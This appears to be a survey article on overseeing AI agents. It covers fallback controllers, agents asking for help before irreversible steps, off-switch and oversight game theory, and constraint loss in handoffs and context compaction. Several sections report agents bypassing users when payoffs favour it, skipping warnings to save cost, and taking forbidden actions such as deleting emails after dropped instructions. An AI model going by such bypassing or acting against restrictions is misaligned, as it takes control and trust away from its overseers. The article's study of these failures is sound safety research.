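A filter can also hide an agent's mistakes from it during training. Phan and colleagues trained networks to balance a simulated pendulum. In one version, a fallback replaced each unrecoverable command and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network received a penalty for the command and the run ended safely. In tests from 1,000 starting positions, the networks that had learned from replacements issued an unrecoverable command in every run, while those that had received penalties never did. An overseer that silently corrects an agent may therefore have to stay in place permanently.

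### Two systems that overrule pilots

In aviation, the capable controller can be a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

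According to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored terrain map and warns the pilot if a crash is likely. If the pilot does not react, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and climbs at 5 g. It returns control once the aircraft is on a safe path. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots.

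Hobbs and colleagues list preventing collisions third among the system's requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The developers wanted the system to act only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. They chose a margin of less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, based on a 1995 study of when pilots felt they had to act. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn the system off, which may explain why not interfering ranks above preventing collisions.

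The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that could also override the pilots' control of the aircraft's pitch. Creedy (2019) explains in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* that it was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air appeared too steep, MCAS pushed the nose down. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, a false reading caused MCAS to do this repeatedly while the crew tried to keep the nose up. All 189 people on board died.

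Indonesian investigators found that MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor, and that the replacement sensor on this aircraft was badly calibrated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). According to their final report, quoted in Anchorage Daily News (2019), the aircraft manuals and pilot training did not mention MCAS, which made it hard for the crew to identify the problem and apply the right procedure. The investigators also blamed maintenance and the crew's own mistakes.

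Auto GCAS saved lives and MCAS contributed to a crash, although both returned control after short interventions. The main difference is how they dealt with bad information. Auto GCAS must not act if a system it depends on has failed, and separate monitors check for such failures. MCAS had no adequate check on its sensor. The false reading persisted, so MCAS intervened again after each pause. An overseer cannot correct its own mistake if it uses the same faulty reading to decide both when to take control and when to return it.

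The pilots' knowledge also mattered. F-16 pilots learn about Auto GCAS in training, see on their display when it acts, and can interrupt it or turn it off. It flies a manoeuvre they would fly themselves. The Lion Air crew had to diagnose a system they had not been told about while it was counteracting their inputs.

The mathematical guarantees do not cover a case like MCAS, because they assume correct information about the system's state. Suppose the sensor in the braking example overstates the distance by 20 metres. The fallback then takes over 22 metres from the obstacle instead of 42, and the car hits it at about 14 m/s. One protection is to compare sensors that work in different ways, since two of the same kind may fail together. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the Simplex idea to perception by having a learned system and a safety system cooperate to detect what is around the vehicle.

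### Tasks without a known fallback

Runtime assurance needs a state in which the system can safely remain. A car can park, an aircraft can circle for as long as its fuel lasts, and a spacecraft can stay in a safe orbit. A surgical robot halfway through a cut may have no such state, because stopping could be as harmful as continuing.

It also needs a model that predicts what each command will do. If a wet road reduces the car's deceleration from 5 to 4 m/s² and the fallback takes over at 42 metres, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. Designers can plan for the worst road they expect by having the fallback take over at 52 metres, but it then intervenes earlier on dry roads too. Too much caution makes the capable controller useless, and a condition nobody foresaw invalidates the guarantee.

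Choosing a fallback is harder when there are several dangers at once. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also leave its permitted airspace. One experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, even if the aircraft then crosses the airspace boundary. A single system that considers both dangers together might avoid both, but takes much longer to develop. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each application.

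Software agents rarely have equations like those for a braking car, but a fallback can still work if the result is easy to check. Sha gives the example of a fast, unverified sorting program and a slow, verified one. The system runs the fast program, checks whether the list is in order, and uses the slow program if the answer is wrong or late. In the database job, a similar check could confirm that the agent copied every record, but not that it kept the current version of conflicting records, because the data doesn't show which version is current.

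## Asking for help one step at a time when mistakes cannot be undone

When no automatic check can settle a question, as with the conflicting records in the database job, the agent can ask the engineer about that one step. But it has to recognise which steps to ask about, and it cannot learn this by trial and error if the first serious mistake ruins the job.

### Surviving a thousand steps

Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, and each carries a 0.1% chance of an irreversible disaster. The chance of finishing safely is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. When the risk at each step is small, this chance is close to e^(−H), where H is the sum of the risks over all the steps, which is 1 in this example.

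Now suppose 100 of the steps carry 90% of the total risk, or 0.9% each, and the other 900 carry the rest. If the agent asks for help at those 100 steps and the answers are always right, H falls to 0.1.

| When the agent asks | Remaining H | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 37% |
| At 100 steps chosen at random | 0.9 | 41% |
| When an alarm goes off that catches half the total risk | 0.5 | 61% |
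| At the 100 dangerous steps | 0.1 | 90% |

The second and last rows involve the same number of questions, so nearly all the benefit comes from asking at the right steps.

The engineer could also take over for good at the first dangerous step. Suppose every tenth step is dangerous and the engineer has a 0.01% risk of disaster at any step. A one-way handoff raises the chance of survival from 89.6% to 90.5%, but the engineer does 991 steps instead of 100. Helping one step at a time requires 199 switches, so it saves work only if each switch takes less effort than about 4.5 steps.

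### Why trial and error fails

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a simple example of a trap. An agent has two actions. In one possible world, the first action always earns a reward and the second leads to a state where the agent never earns a reward again. In another, the effects of the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in can find out only by risking the trap.

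Most mathematical guarantees for learning agents assume either that there are no traps, meaning states the agent cannot recover from, or that the agent returns to the start after each attempt. According to Kosoy, algorithms with such guarantees for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter. Another approach compares the agent with the best it could do from its current state. An agent in a trap then counts as successful, because nothing it could do there would be better.

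Kosoy instead lets the agent delegate single actions to an overseer who never enters traps. The agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the world and the overseer. It acts alone only if the overseer might take the same action under every hypothesis it has not discarded. The number of delegations grows roughly with the fourth root of the time horizon, so a horizon 10,000 times as long needs only about ten times as many delegations. The agent can become better than its overseer, who only has to choose the best action some of the time. But the proof covers only a finite number of situations, and a real agent may never see exactly the same situation twice.

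### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, allow infinitely many situations. At each step, the agent sees a situation x and either chooses an action or asks an overseer, whom they call a mentor. Let μ_t be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all T steps is the product

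μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

The agent's regret is the overseer's product minus the agent's. If the overseer would survive 99% of the time and the agent 95%, the regret is 0.04.

The usual goal in learning theory is to shrink the average loss per step. By that standard, an agent that makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps and 1,000 mistakes in a million is doing well, because its error rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%. But a falling error rate is not enough when each mistake may be fatal. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total regret to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero, since otherwise it could ask every time.

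The agent never observes μ, because in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the overseer's answers, so it needs some way to apply an answer to new situations. The theorems assume "local generalisation": if the agent is in situation x and uses the overseer's answer for a similar situation x′, the chance of avoiding catastrophe changes by at most

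L × (distance between x and x′),

where L is a constant.

### When a limited number of questions is not enough

Local generalisation alone does not make the problem solvable. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any agent has regret approaching 1 if the share of steps on which it asks for help shrinks to zero. This means the agent is almost certain not to survive where the overseer certainly would.

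The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and an answer in one section doesn't help identify the safe action in the next. The danger of the wrong action is zero at the edges of a section and highest in the middle, which keeps it within the limit set by L.

With a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and situations spread evenly between 0 and 1, the wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks 1,000 questions leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and has to guess in them. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times, which brings the total risk H to about 11 and its chance of survival to roughly 1 in 77,000.

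Ten thousand well-placed questions would have solved this case. The theorem holds because the worst case can always have more sections than the agent has questions. The sections can only divide the situations so finely, though, because smaller sections make each wrong guess less dangerous. The proof therefore uses a number of sections that grows faster than the number of questions but slower than the number of steps.

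### When it is enough

The agent can succeed if the overseer's way of choosing actions is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that it belongs to a known class of rules, and that an ordinary learner could learn this class if mistakes were harmless. They measure simplicity in two ways:

- The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the rules in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. For rules of the form "stop if the temperature is above some limit", it is 1. With two temperatures, no such rule stops at the lower one and continues at the higher one.
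- The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent who picks each situation can force on the best learner. For the temperature rules it is infinite, because the opponent can keep picking temperatures close to the unknown limit.

A finite Littlestone dimension is enough on its own, while a finite VC dimension is enough if the situations are "smooth", meaning random enough that an opponent cannot choose exactly the ones the learner handles worst. Both dimensions are infinite for the class in the impossibility proof.

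The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. It gives a weight to each rule in a finite set that approximates the whole class.
2. At random steps, it asks the overseer and lowers the weights of the rules that disagree with the answer.
3. At other steps, it picks a rule at random according to the weights, and that rule proposes an action.
4. It looks for the most similar past situation in which the overseer chose the same action. If that situation is too far away, it asks. Otherwise it acts.

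Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and the check limits the harm of each one. Suppose a single number describes each situation, L is 1 and there are a million steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm makes about 100 mistakes. It acts alone only within 1/10,000 of a past answer, so each mistake adds at most a 1 in 10,000 risk, or at most 1% in total. With a million times as many steps, it makes 100 times as many mistakes, but the maximum risk from each is 10,000 times smaller, so the total is at most 0.01%.

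The share of steps spent on questions also falls. In the million-step example, random questions take up about 10% of the steps, and unfamiliar situations add only about 10,000 more questions, because that many answers cover the whole range at that distance.

More complex situations are much harder to cover. The table uses the theorem's growth rates, again without constants and logarithms, so its values are rough sizes, not predictions.

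| Numbers that describe a situation | Steps | Share of steps with a question | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 10% | 1% |
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 1 million | 72% | 52% |
| 10 | 1 trillion | 52% | 27% |

With ten numbers, which is very few for a robot or a software agent, the guarantee is too weak to be useful even after a trillion steps. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but gives little indication of how many questions a practical agent would need to ask.

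### From avoiding disaster to doing the job well

An agent that only avoids disaster may still achieve nothing. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to tasks in which the agent also has to earn rewards and its actions permanently affect later situations. They compare the agent with an overseer who starts from the same place but does the task separately. If the agent falls into a trap that the overseer would have avoided, every reward it misses afterwards counts against it.

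The proof first shows that any good learning algorithm that receives the right answer after every step still works if it receives the answer only at randomly chosen steps. It then shows that adding the check for unfamiliar situations makes the algorithm avoid catastrophe. Finally, it shows that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in every permitted environment also earns nearly as much as the overseer.

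The last stage works because "catastrophe" can mean any departure from the situations the overseer would have reached. If the total chance of such a departure is R, the agent loses at most about R × T reward over T steps. The average loss per step is therefore at most about R, which approaches zero.

The agent still has to ask many questions. If each situation is described by ten numbers and the agent takes a million steps, the growth rate implies that it would ask on about half the steps and could lose about half the reward. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest starting the agent with a set of recorded examples, which would spare the overseer many of the early questions.

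### What the overseer has to be able to do

In all these theorems, the overseer answers immediately at any step, and nothing changes until the answer arrives. This fits the database job if the agent can pause safely, but not a moving car. The theorems also have no rule for what the agent should do if no answer comes.

The overseer's answers also have to be safe. In the survival example, suppose the agent still asks at exactly the right moments, but the overseer has a 0.1% risk of causing the disaster at each of the 100 dangerous steps. The chance of survival falls from 90% to 82%. At a 0.5% risk, it falls to 55%.

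Plaut and colleagues do not require a perfect overseer, but their guarantee only measures the agent against the overseer. If the overseer would eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent with zero regret will too. They argue that high-stakes uses should have an overseer who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid a use if no such overseer exists. The theorems also assume that the overseer follows a fixed rule based on the same situation the agent sees. A tired engineer or a remote assistant looking at an outdated picture breaks this assumption.

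The limit covers the total number of questions but not when the agent asks them. The agent asks most when it is new, because almost everything is unfamiliar then. A fleet of agents may also meet the same unfamiliar event at once, as Waymo's cars did during the San Francisco power cut, and overseers are then unlikely to give the immediate answers that the proof requires.

The agent needs a reliable measure of how similar two situations are. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built.

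### Agents that ask too late

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well existing detectors work in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it and kept running. When it asked for help, a second agent trained on the test levels chose its next action.

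Asking for help improved results over 1,000 levels, even when the agent asked rarely. But rules based on the agent's uncertainty usually made it ask at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random steps worked better than these rules, and about as well as using a program that looks for unusual images. Trinh and colleagues suspect that asking at random did well because some requests came early, when the helper could still guide the agent to the coin.

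They then trained a rule on the test levels themselves to see how well requests for help could be timed. Given the game image, the rule triggered requests on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent, and it did better than the helper alone. A similar rule given only the agent's internal representation triggered requests more often when the coin was absent (13.4% of steps) than when it was present (6.1%). Running right was enough in training, so the agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin. An alarm based on that representation therefore could not have detected that the coin had moved.

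Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, studied the problem on a larger scale. In their setup, called "yield and request control", a rule determines at every step whether the agent or an expert acts, including when the agent takes control back. The agent has mastered its training tasks but is tested on different ones, and the rule is learned without access to the expert or the test tasks.

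Danesh and colleagues simulated the test so they could choose among candidate rules without the expert. They trained a weaker version of the agent on only a few tasks and used the original agent as the expert. They then ran the real test with the candidate that coordinated this pair best. The score subtracted a penalty for each step the expert took and averaged the results over several penalty sizes.

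Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks, and trained more than 2,600 rules. No method was best in more than three environments. Asking for help at random with a well-chosen probability again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Methods that used the simulated test came first in 14 environments, but the researchers had left out environments where they could not build a suitable weak agent.

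The main weakness was the candidate rules for deciding who should act. Choosing among them with full knowledge of the test helped little in most environments, but candidates trained on the test tasks with the real expert did much better in 10 of the 19. A single threshold on uncertainty or unfamiliarity is probably too simple.

Asking for help at random will not work as well with every overseer. The experts in both studies were programs that could take over for one step without delay, and neither study penalized switching. Asking at random also protects poorly against mistakes when most of the risk is in a few steps, as the survival example shows.

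Coding agents built on language models have similar trouble recognising when they need help. *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models completed 75% to 89% of tasks when they had all the necessary information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to notice for themselves that something was missing or ambiguous. It also found that reinforcement learning can close this gap.

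### Play or ask, trust or oversee

In the models so far, the overseer always answers. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) also models whether the overseer pays attention. At each step, a trained agent proposes an action. A control layer around the agent chooses "play" (act alone) or "ask", while the human chooses "trust" or "oversee" at the same time. The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the control layer asks and the human oversees. In the other three cases, the proposed action goes ahead. The model extends the off-switch game, a one-shot model of whether a machine will let a person switch it off.

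The main theorem gives a condition under which more autonomy cannot harm the human. It has two parts. The game must be a "Markov potential game", in which a single quantity Φ tracks both sides' incentives. If either side changes its own behaviour, its expected value changes by exactly as much as Φ. The values then have the form

agent's value = Φ + (a term that depends only on the human's behaviour)

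human's value = Φ + (a term that depends only on the agent's behaviour).

The other part, the "ask-burden" assumption, is that the human's extra term does not fall when the agent switches from asking to playing.

Suppose the agent makes this switch in one situation and gains 3. The human's behaviour has not changed, so Φ must have risen by 3. If being left alone is worth 1 to the human, the human gains 4 in total. The human can lose only if the ask-burden assumption fails. For example, if the human learned something worth 5 from each question, the switch would leave the human 2 worse off.

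### How demanding the condition is

The condition assumes most of what one would want to prove. The simplest way to satisfy it is to give both sides the same reward, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the result is then straightforward, since whatever benefits one side benefits the other. In practice, the designer has to write a shared reward that penalises questions, oversight and unsafe actions. This works only for dangers the designer has listed, and only if training makes the agent pursue that reward.

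They also give an example in which the human and the agent have different rewards and the human can correct the system only by shutting it down. This example requires the human to value the agent's proposed action at least as much as the agent does. That condition fails when the agent's reward favors something the human doesn't want, which is when oversight matters most.

An approximate version allows the rewards to differ slightly. If each side's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can reduce the human's total discounted reward by at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 40. An unsafe action in the paper's gridworld carries a penalty of 50, so even small differences allow a serious loss.

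The theorem also assumes that the human's behaviour stays the same when the agent changes. If the human becomes less attentive when asked fewer questions, the guarantee does not apply.

### Learning to ask before the lava

Overman and Bayati trained an agent to reach a goal along dirt paths in the 10-by-12 gridworld. They then placed lava on those paths in three places, all on the agent's usual route, and left the agent unchanged. The simulated human could recognise immediate danger but did not know the way to the goal, so it corrected the agent by picking a safe move at random.

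The agent's control layer and the human each learned independently, using the shared reward. This reward included a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the agent still reached the goal. Both sides intervened about half the time at first and 28.2% of the time by the end, mostly near the lava. An overseer who is worse at the task can therefore still keep an agent safe, if they can recognise danger and the agent asks in time.

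However, the two sides learned where to intervene by trial and error, with the agent entering the lava along the way. This is possible in a simulation but not in a job where the first such mistake is final. The size of the penalty matters too. By Overman and Bayati's formula, a penalty of 50 guarantees a safe result only if every unsafe way of playing has at least a 40% chance of a violation. If some have only a 1% chance, the penalty has to exceed 2,000. (The true threshold is higher still, because the proof does not discount violations that happen later.)

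They also tested the game on 144 office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the user has not said for how long. One language model with 30 billion parameters played the agent's control layer, and another of the same size played the human. On 30 tasks held back from training, the average reward rose from about −20 to 8.4. The agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones.

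These rates are close to what the survival example requires, but the test was easier than real work. Another language model had turned each task into a diagram of seven to ten states with the risky ones marked, and the rewards in training depended on those marks. If the agent asked and the overseer looked, the next step was always safe. No people took part, so the experiment does not show how a human overseer would respond if they were busy or misjudged the danger.

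## Overseers who know less than the agent

Most guarantees for agents that ask for help assume the overseer sees the same situation as the agent. But an engineer called in at step 40 of the database job has not seen the first 39 steps, and a supervisor on a warehouse floor cannot read a robot's sensors. In such cases the agent can have a good reason not to ask. When it does ask or hand over control, the outcome depends heavily on what it tells the overseer.

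### Why an unsure agent lets a human decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts with the opposite case, in which the human knows more. A robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, so both receive the same payoff.

| Robot's choice | Human would switch it off | Human would let it act |
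|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the database agent plans to delete one version of the conflicting records. It estimates a 70% chance that the deletion is worth 10 and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Deleting at once is worth 7 − 6 = 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the agent waits, an engineer who knows the right answer allows the deletion only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

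Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better whenever U could be either positive or negative. This result depends on the human's choice reflecting U. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

The argument weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the engineer gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, waiting is worth 4.4, still more than the 1 from acting. But if the agent is 99% sure that the deletion is good, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting for this engineer only 7.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. However, an agent with unjustified confidence may treat a competent adult the same way.

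Designers can't solve this by making the agent as unsure as possible about what the human wants, because it then does less useful work, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In the Oversight Game of Overman and Bayati, the agent asks because of the reward it was trained on, so it doesn't have to be unsure what the human wants.

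### When each side knows something the other does not

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives both the AI and its overseer private information. In its main example, an assistant has obtained code for deleting a user's files. The code is either legacy, which works only on version 1.0 of the operating system, or modern, which works only on version 2.0. Only the assistant knows which kind of code it has, and only the user knows which version the computer runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

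| User's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from the request. A user with version 1.0 would get an average payoff of −1 by agreeing, so they refuse. A user with version 2.0 would get an average of 2, so they agree. The expected payoff of always asking is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

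The assistant does better if it runs legacy code without asking and checks with the user only about modern code. The user gives the same answers as before, but the assistant now also gains 3 when it has legacy code for version 1.0, which the user would have refused. The expected payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75, the most the two can achieve without talking. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time, although both want the same thing.

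If the assistant could tell the user which kind of code it has, the user would always decide correctly, and the payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that can pass on everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the human without lowering the payoff. They also prove that the agent never needs to defer if the human can pass on everything they know.

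Between these extremes, giving the overseer better information can make the agent defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the user at first cannot tell versions 1.0 and 1.1 apart, and the assistant should always ask before running code. Once the user can tell them apart, the best policy is to ask only about the more dangerous of the two kinds of code, and the payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. The user and assistant can now run the code in every case except the one with the worst outcome, but only if the assistant runs the less dangerous code without asking.

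Extra communication can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct a case in which the agent may observe any of three things, two of them rare. If it can send no message, it should always defer. If it can choose between two messages, it can use them to tell the human which rare thing it has seen, and act alone in the common case. With three messages, it should always defer again. (With the printed payoffs, always deferring does equally well when there are two messages, but slightly raising one payoff breaks the tie.)

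These results assume a single decision, a rational human, and no penalty for taking up the human's attention. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. Bypassing the user is best only according to the payoffs in the table, which may leave out things the user cares about. Designers can remove the agent's reason to bypass the overseer by giving the overseer a complete account of what the agent has seen, but a partial improvement in what the overseer knows does not guarantee more deference.

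### A request as a warning

A request for help informs an overseer who knows what prompts it. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, analyzes what happens when the overseer ignores this information. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot can grab an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the operator knows only that 30% of such grasps are hazardous. A safe grasp has a payoff of 430 and a hazardous one −840, and asking for help reduces the payoff by 100.

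Given what the operator knows, the expected value of the grasp is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. An operator who relies on this figure will approve the grasp if the robot asks. The robot expects this, so it saves the 100 by not asking and topples the stack, although it knew of the danger and the operator could have stopped it.

If both understand that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, a request raises the operator's estimate from 30% to 100%. The operator then stops the grasp, as they would at any estimate above 34%. Requests lose their value as warnings if they become routine. If the robot also asked before half of its safe grasps, a request would still raise the estimate to 46%, but if it asked before every grasp, the estimate would stay at 30%.

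Over repeated grasps, the operator would also learn about the danger by seeing stacks topple, but learning this way causes damage. Tong's model is purely theoretical, so it does not show how real operators interpret requests.

### How a "must" becomes a "maybe"

When an agent asks about one action, the overseer only has to answer yes or no. An overseer who takes over a job also needs to know what restrictions apply to the rest of it, and a written handoff can easily leave these out.

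Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* by giving language models fictional office tasks. In one task, an agent has to send a vendor summary before a deadline, but sharing it outside the company requires a security review that nobody has approved. The handoff still mentions the approval but describes it as a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent notes that approval is missing and tries to send the summary anyway.

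Each test had three stages:

1. A reviewer with the full record identified the restriction.
2. A model wrote a handoff under one of several conditions, such as having to fit the restriction into an existing plan.
3. An executor received the handoff, the goal and a list of possible actions, but not the underlying policy, and chose what to do.

The permissions stayed the same, and the reviewer had identified the restriction correctly in all 1,296 episodes. For the main conditions, the table shows how often the handoff weakened or lost the restriction and how often the executor then chose a forbidden action.

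| Handoff condition | Restriction weakened or lost | Forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Deadline placed before the restriction | 34.2% | 28.3% |
| Apparent consensus | 35.0% | 25.0% |
| Similar past case cited | 38.3% | 24.2% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Restriction fitted into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated statements that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
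| Several rounds of summarising | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarising in a format that keeps the key fields | 27.8% | 0% |

Repeated summarising damaged the most handoffs, but leaving the approval to the next agent led to about twice as many forbidden actions. One likely reason is that an agent given a vague duty to check can treat it as optional.

These rates are not estimates for real offices, because most of the conditions were designed to put pressure on the restriction, and the executors were told to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to let mere caveats stop them. But the problem also occurred without unusual pressure. In a separate comparison of 48 episodes per condition, an ordinary handoff weakened the restriction every time, and the executor chose a forbidden action in 54.2% of episodes.

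Sun and colleagues then tried to repair 64 handoffs, running each through two executors. Without repairs, the executors chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. The rate fell to zero when the researchers added four facts: that the action must not go ahead, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The first fact mattered most. In a related test, stating only what was missing lowered the rate from 81.2% to 73.4%, while adding only the instruction to stop lowered it to zero.

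Telling the executor to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions to 1.6%. But the handoff remained damaged, so another agent that read it without the same instruction could still make the mistake.

### Agents that brief themselves

An agent can lose a restriction without any change of control. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long job fills the window, the surrounding software typically replaces the history with a summary, which is called context compaction, and the agent continues from there. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the summaries kept only 17% of users' side instructions on average. In one test, a user asked for suggestions about which emails to delete and told the agent not to act yet. The agent deleted emails in none of 100 sessions before compaction and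 in 30 of 100 afterwards. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced this to 13.

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar loss with stronger models on long programming jobs. Of the task's three rules against cheating, on average about one was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. The agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but it can't recover a dropped instruction that existed only in the conversation.

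This matters for step-level intervention because an overseer's correction is often that kind of instruction. If the engineer says at step 40 never to delete records without a backup, the agent may have lost the rule by step 80. Wang and colleagues kept over 90% of instructions by storing them separately and attaching them to each summary. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls the wider problem "constraint drift" and argues that systems must maintain restrictions throughout the work instead of stating them once.

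### Taking over half-finished work

A successor also has to find out what the first agent did. KC and Budathoki (2026) measured the effort this takes in *Handoff Debt*. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points in 75 software tasks and used a one-way handoff to have a second agent finish each job. The successor always received the same files, alone or with a full log of the first agent's work, a free-form summary, or a structured note.

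Successors needed 57% to 59% fewer steps (model actions and tool results) with the full log than with the files alone, and 20% to 46% fewer with either kind of note. But the successor's opening prompt was about nine times as long with the log as with the notes. The share of tasks solved rose less consistently, by 6 to 15 percentage points with the log and 1 to 11 with notes. So a capable successor can reconstruct much of the history from the files, but doing so takes many extra steps.

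At 61 of the 181 points, the first agent had already solved the task, so the successor only had to avoid breaking the solution. Preserving finished work matters even more when actions affect the outside world. In *Do Not Restart*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that has to pay an invoice and send the receipt. The agent has paid the invoice the user confirmed but has not yet sent the receipt when a stronger model takes over. The successor would pay twice if it started again, and would leave the receipt unsent if it saw the payment and declared success.

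Their method has four steps:

1. Before the successor proposes anything, the system lists what is fixed (the choice of invoice and the payment) and what remains to be done (sending the receipt). It builds this list from the request, the work so far and the receipts returned by the tools, and the successor cannot change it.
2. The successor plans all the remaining work, if possible by trying it out on a copy of the environment.
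3. The system compares the whole plan with the list, and rejects it if it repeats the payment or leaves out the receipt.
4. The system carries out the plan and counts an item as done only when the real tool confirms it.

Checking the whole plan is important because checking each action can block a second payment but cannot reveal that the plan omits sending the receipt.

Deng and colleagues prove that if the method reports success, the finished work on the list is intact and every remaining item is done. The guarantee assumes that the tool descriptions, checks and confirmations are sound, and it covers the user's original request only if the list is complete. The method may fail to find an acceptable plan, and if a real action fails halfway, it stops without undoing the earlier ones.

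The method was tested on five sets of simulated tasks, including retail and airline customer service. GPT-5.4-mini started each task, and GPT-5.5 could take over once some of the work was fixed and some remained.

| Arrangement | Average success rate | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini alone | 58.5% | $19 |
| GPT-5.5 takes over directly | 58.9% | $69 |
| With the list | 62.1% | $47 |
| With the list and a plan for all remaining work | 65.4% | $45 |
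| Full method, with checks | 70.8% | $39 |
| GPT-5.5 alone from the start | 69.6% | $108 |

Having the stronger model take over directly worked hardly better than letting the weaker one finish, and it cost more than three times as much. With the full method, the pair did about as well as the stronger model alone for roughly a third of the cost. A stronger overseer therefore helps little if it misunderstands the state of the work it takes over.

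The list is the weak point. An audit found that it omitted six of the 68 lasting changes that still had to be made. Later checks caught four of these omissions, but in the other two cases the system wrongly reported that the task was finished. Of the 43 plans that the checks actively rejected, 25 had left out something on the list. The tests covered a single handoff per task in environments where tools confirm what they have done, whereas no tool confirms a promise made to a customer in conversation.

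### What each structure demands of a briefing

None of these experiments compares one-way handoff, step-level intervention and shared control on the same task, so the comparison that follows is inference.

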